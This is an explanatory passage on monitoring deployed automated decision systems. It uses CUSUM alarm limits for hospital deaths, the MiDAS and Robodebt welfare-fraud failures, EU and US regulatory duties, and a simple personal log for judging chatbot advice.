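The owner still has to decide when a rise in deaths is more than bad luck. Suppose the hospital expects 10 deaths a week. If the number varies only by chance, its standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. A common rule is to investigate any week that is more than three standard deviations above the expected figure:

10 + 3 × 3.2 ≈ 19

Now suppose an update makes the software worse, and 14 patients die every week instead of 10. The rule never triggers an investigation, because no week has more than 19 deaths.

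A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this problem by adding up small excesses. Each week the hospital subtracts an allowance of 12 from the number of deaths and adds the result to a running total, which can't fall below zero. The allowance is halfway between the 10 deaths the hospital expects and the 14 it wants to detect.

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's deaths − 12)

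| Week | Deaths | Excess over 12 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 2 | 8 |

If the hospital sets the limit at 8, the chart raises the alarm in week four, after 16 extra deaths. A week with the usual 10 deaths lowers the total by 2, so an occasional bad week followed by normal ones has no lasting effect.

These limits are only illustrations. Lowering the limit shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. A limit of 4 would have raised the alarm in week two but would also cause far more false alarms, while a limit of 12 would have taken until week six. Real deaths also vary from week to week, so the fairest comparison between the two rules uses averages over many possible sequences of weekly deaths.

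| Rule | Average time to a false alarm, at 10 deaths a week | Average time to a correct alarm, at 14 deaths a week |
|---|---|---|
| One week above 19 | About 5½ years | 13 weeks |
| CUSUM with a limit of 8 | About 1½ years | 4 to 5 weeks |

The hospital would have to accept a false alarm every year and a half to learn of a real problem about two months sooner. That seems worthwhile if a false alarm takes a few days to investigate, but not if every alarm shuts down a useful system. The hospital could use the lower limit to start an investigation and a higher one to pause the software.

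The expected figure of 10 should rise and fall with the number of patients and how ill they are, or a flu epidemic will trigger the alarm every winter. An alarm doesn't identify the cause of the deaths, so the owner should first check whether the records are correct and whether the patients have changed, and then whether someone has updated the software. Deaths are a late sign of trouble, but the same method works for the number of alerts, overrides or successful appeals, any of which may change earlier.

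### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million and began operating in late 2013. Its tasks included deciding whether people who had received unemployment benefits had committed fraud. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the state designed the system to run without human intervention.

MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state later reviewed some of these cases and concluded that the system had been wrong in 93% of them. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a second group of about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The agency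 was checking its own work and hadn't finished, so the final figure may differ. The lower rate suggests that staff involvement may have helped, though the agency may also have sent different kinds of cases to staff.

The agency blamed 72% of these reversals on averaging earnings over the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for seven weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining six weeks of the quarter. Averaging spreads her $7,000 over all 13 weeks, at about $538 a week, so she seems to have worked while claiming benefits and hidden it. In another 15% of reversals, the agency changed its decision after contacting the claimant and getting new information. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* adds that a fault in importing data often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed.

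Before launch, the agency could have run a baseline test of MiDAS on old claims that its staff had already investigated. Comparing the results could have exposed the averaging error. Even without this test, a random audit of flagged cases would have found the problem within weeks. When half of all accusations are wrong, an auditor who checks 20 of them will find about 10 errors, and has roughly a one in a million chance of finding none. An audit of unflagged cases would have missed the problem, because the system had flagged all the victims.

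Appeals would have been slower, because people can hardly prove they didn't do something when they don't know what they are accused of. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that auditors told the agency to explain better to people why it had accused them.

The agency stopped making fraud decisions automatically in August 2015, almost two years after it began doing so. It kept the computer system, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) describes as antiquated and due for replacement.

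### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake with a simple rule and no AI. From 2015 the government took each welfare recipient's yearly income from tax office records and divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average. If the average was higher than the income the person had declared, the government demanded money back unless the person could prove the debt wrong. A student who worked only in the summer could seem to have earned a wage all year. In 2021 Australia's Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

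The royal commission that investigated the scheme reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the launch, that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. A baseline test on old cases would have shown that the results were also wrong. The next clear warning came in March 2017, when members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began ruling that averaged income couldn't by itself establish a debt. The department didn't challenge these rulings in a higher court, but it kept averaging incomes until November 2019.

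More data would therefore have helped little. The scheme had no owner with a duty to act and no limit fixed in advance. If the department had committed to suspending the scheme as soon as a tribunal rejected its method, the scheme could have stopped more than two and a half years earlier. The number of debts raised and the sums claimed would have given no warning, because the faulty method increased both.

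The EDPS suggests a safeguard that fits both MiDAS and Robodebt. If income records conflict with what a person has declared, a welfare system should detect that it can't settle the matter and pass the case to an official. Both systems instead treated the conflict as evidence against the claimant.

### Duties and current practice

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or rights will have to suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. Article 72 will require providers to collect and analyse data, some of it from deployers, on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The EU has postponed most of these duties, along with its rules on human oversight.

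The two articles create a way to report problems, but they focus on the system and its risks. A hospital could follow the provider's instructions and keep every log without finding out whether fewer patients die. Whether hospitals measure this will depend largely on what the instructions require, and a provider has little reason to ask for a measurement that might embarrass it.

In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had already authorised AI-enabled medical devices for years, asked the public how to measure their performance in actual use. Its questions covered which measures to use, where to get the data, how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The consultation created no new duties.

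Rao and colleagues wrote their document for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The document sorts monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its legal compliance and its large-scale effects. It mostly catalogues what is missing and offers no instructions for monitoring. Participants said they often didn't know what to measure, had no agreed standard to measure against, and had no way to set a baseline or decide how large a change should prompt action. Some organisations don't know which AI systems their staff use, because employees use chatbots through personal accounts.

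This scheme has no separate category for outcomes for affected people; the closest is large-scale effects. The document reports that the field still lacks agreed measures of benefit to people. It also notes that human interaction with AI received relatively more attention in workshop discussions than in published papers, which suggests that research lags behind deployers' concerns.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes a shared service called FRAME, based at Virginia State University, so that organisations don't each have to build their own tests. Thousands of volunteers would use commercial AI systems in realistic scenarios and describe what they did with the output, including when they ignored it or gave up. Automated scripts would run the same scenarios for comparison. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into indicators, such as how much rework the AI caused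 and how often people overrode it.

FRAME could help a deployer decide before launch what to look for, especially with chatbots, which people use in ways that developers don't expect. But it would observe volunteers in scenarios rather than patients or claimants after live decisions, so it couldn't replace a deployer's own records. It is still a proposal, and its paper reports no results.

Few figures exist on how many deployers monitor their systems. The best come from a 2023 national survey of US hospitals, which Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested a model for bias. The hospitals reported their own testing, and any amount counted. The tests covered only the models' predictions. The share of hospitals that track whether patients do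 better is unknown and probably smaller.

### A log for one person

Someone who consults a chatbot privately can use a much simpler version of the same routine, which takes a minute per entry. Before asking, she writes down her own answer and how sure she is of it. Afterwards she adds the chatbot's answer, what she did and, when she finds out, what happened. If her car makes a grinding noise, for example, she might write "brakes, 70%", then add that the chatbot suggested a wheel bearing and, a week later, what the mechanic found.

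Writing her answer down first is the important part, because after reading a confident reply she may believe she thought so all along. Her answer also serves as a baseline. If the log contains only the chatbot's answers, she can learn how often the chatbot is right but not whether she needed it.

Every three months or so she can review the entries in which she and the chatbot disagreed. Suppose there are 20, and the chatbot was right in 14, she was right in 4 and neither was right in 2. She should probably defer to it more on questions like these. But if all 4 of her successes concerned her own town or family, she has also learned where her answers are more reliable than the chatbot's. Twenty cases are too few to be sure, but they are better evidence than her memory, which is likely to favour the most striking successes and failures.

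The log can also be used to check her confidence. If she gave 20 forecasts a 70% chance each and only 10 came true, she is probably overconfident, because if 70% were accurate, 10 or fewer would come true only about one time in 20.

Some decisions have no result that could prove her right or wrong. If she asks whether to leave her job, she can instead log the predictions the choice depends on, such as whether she will find new work within three months. She can also record which way she was leaning before she asked, so she can later see how often the chatbot changed her mind about matters on which it had no special knowledge. The entry should include the model's name and version, because a good record with one model may not carry over to its replacement.
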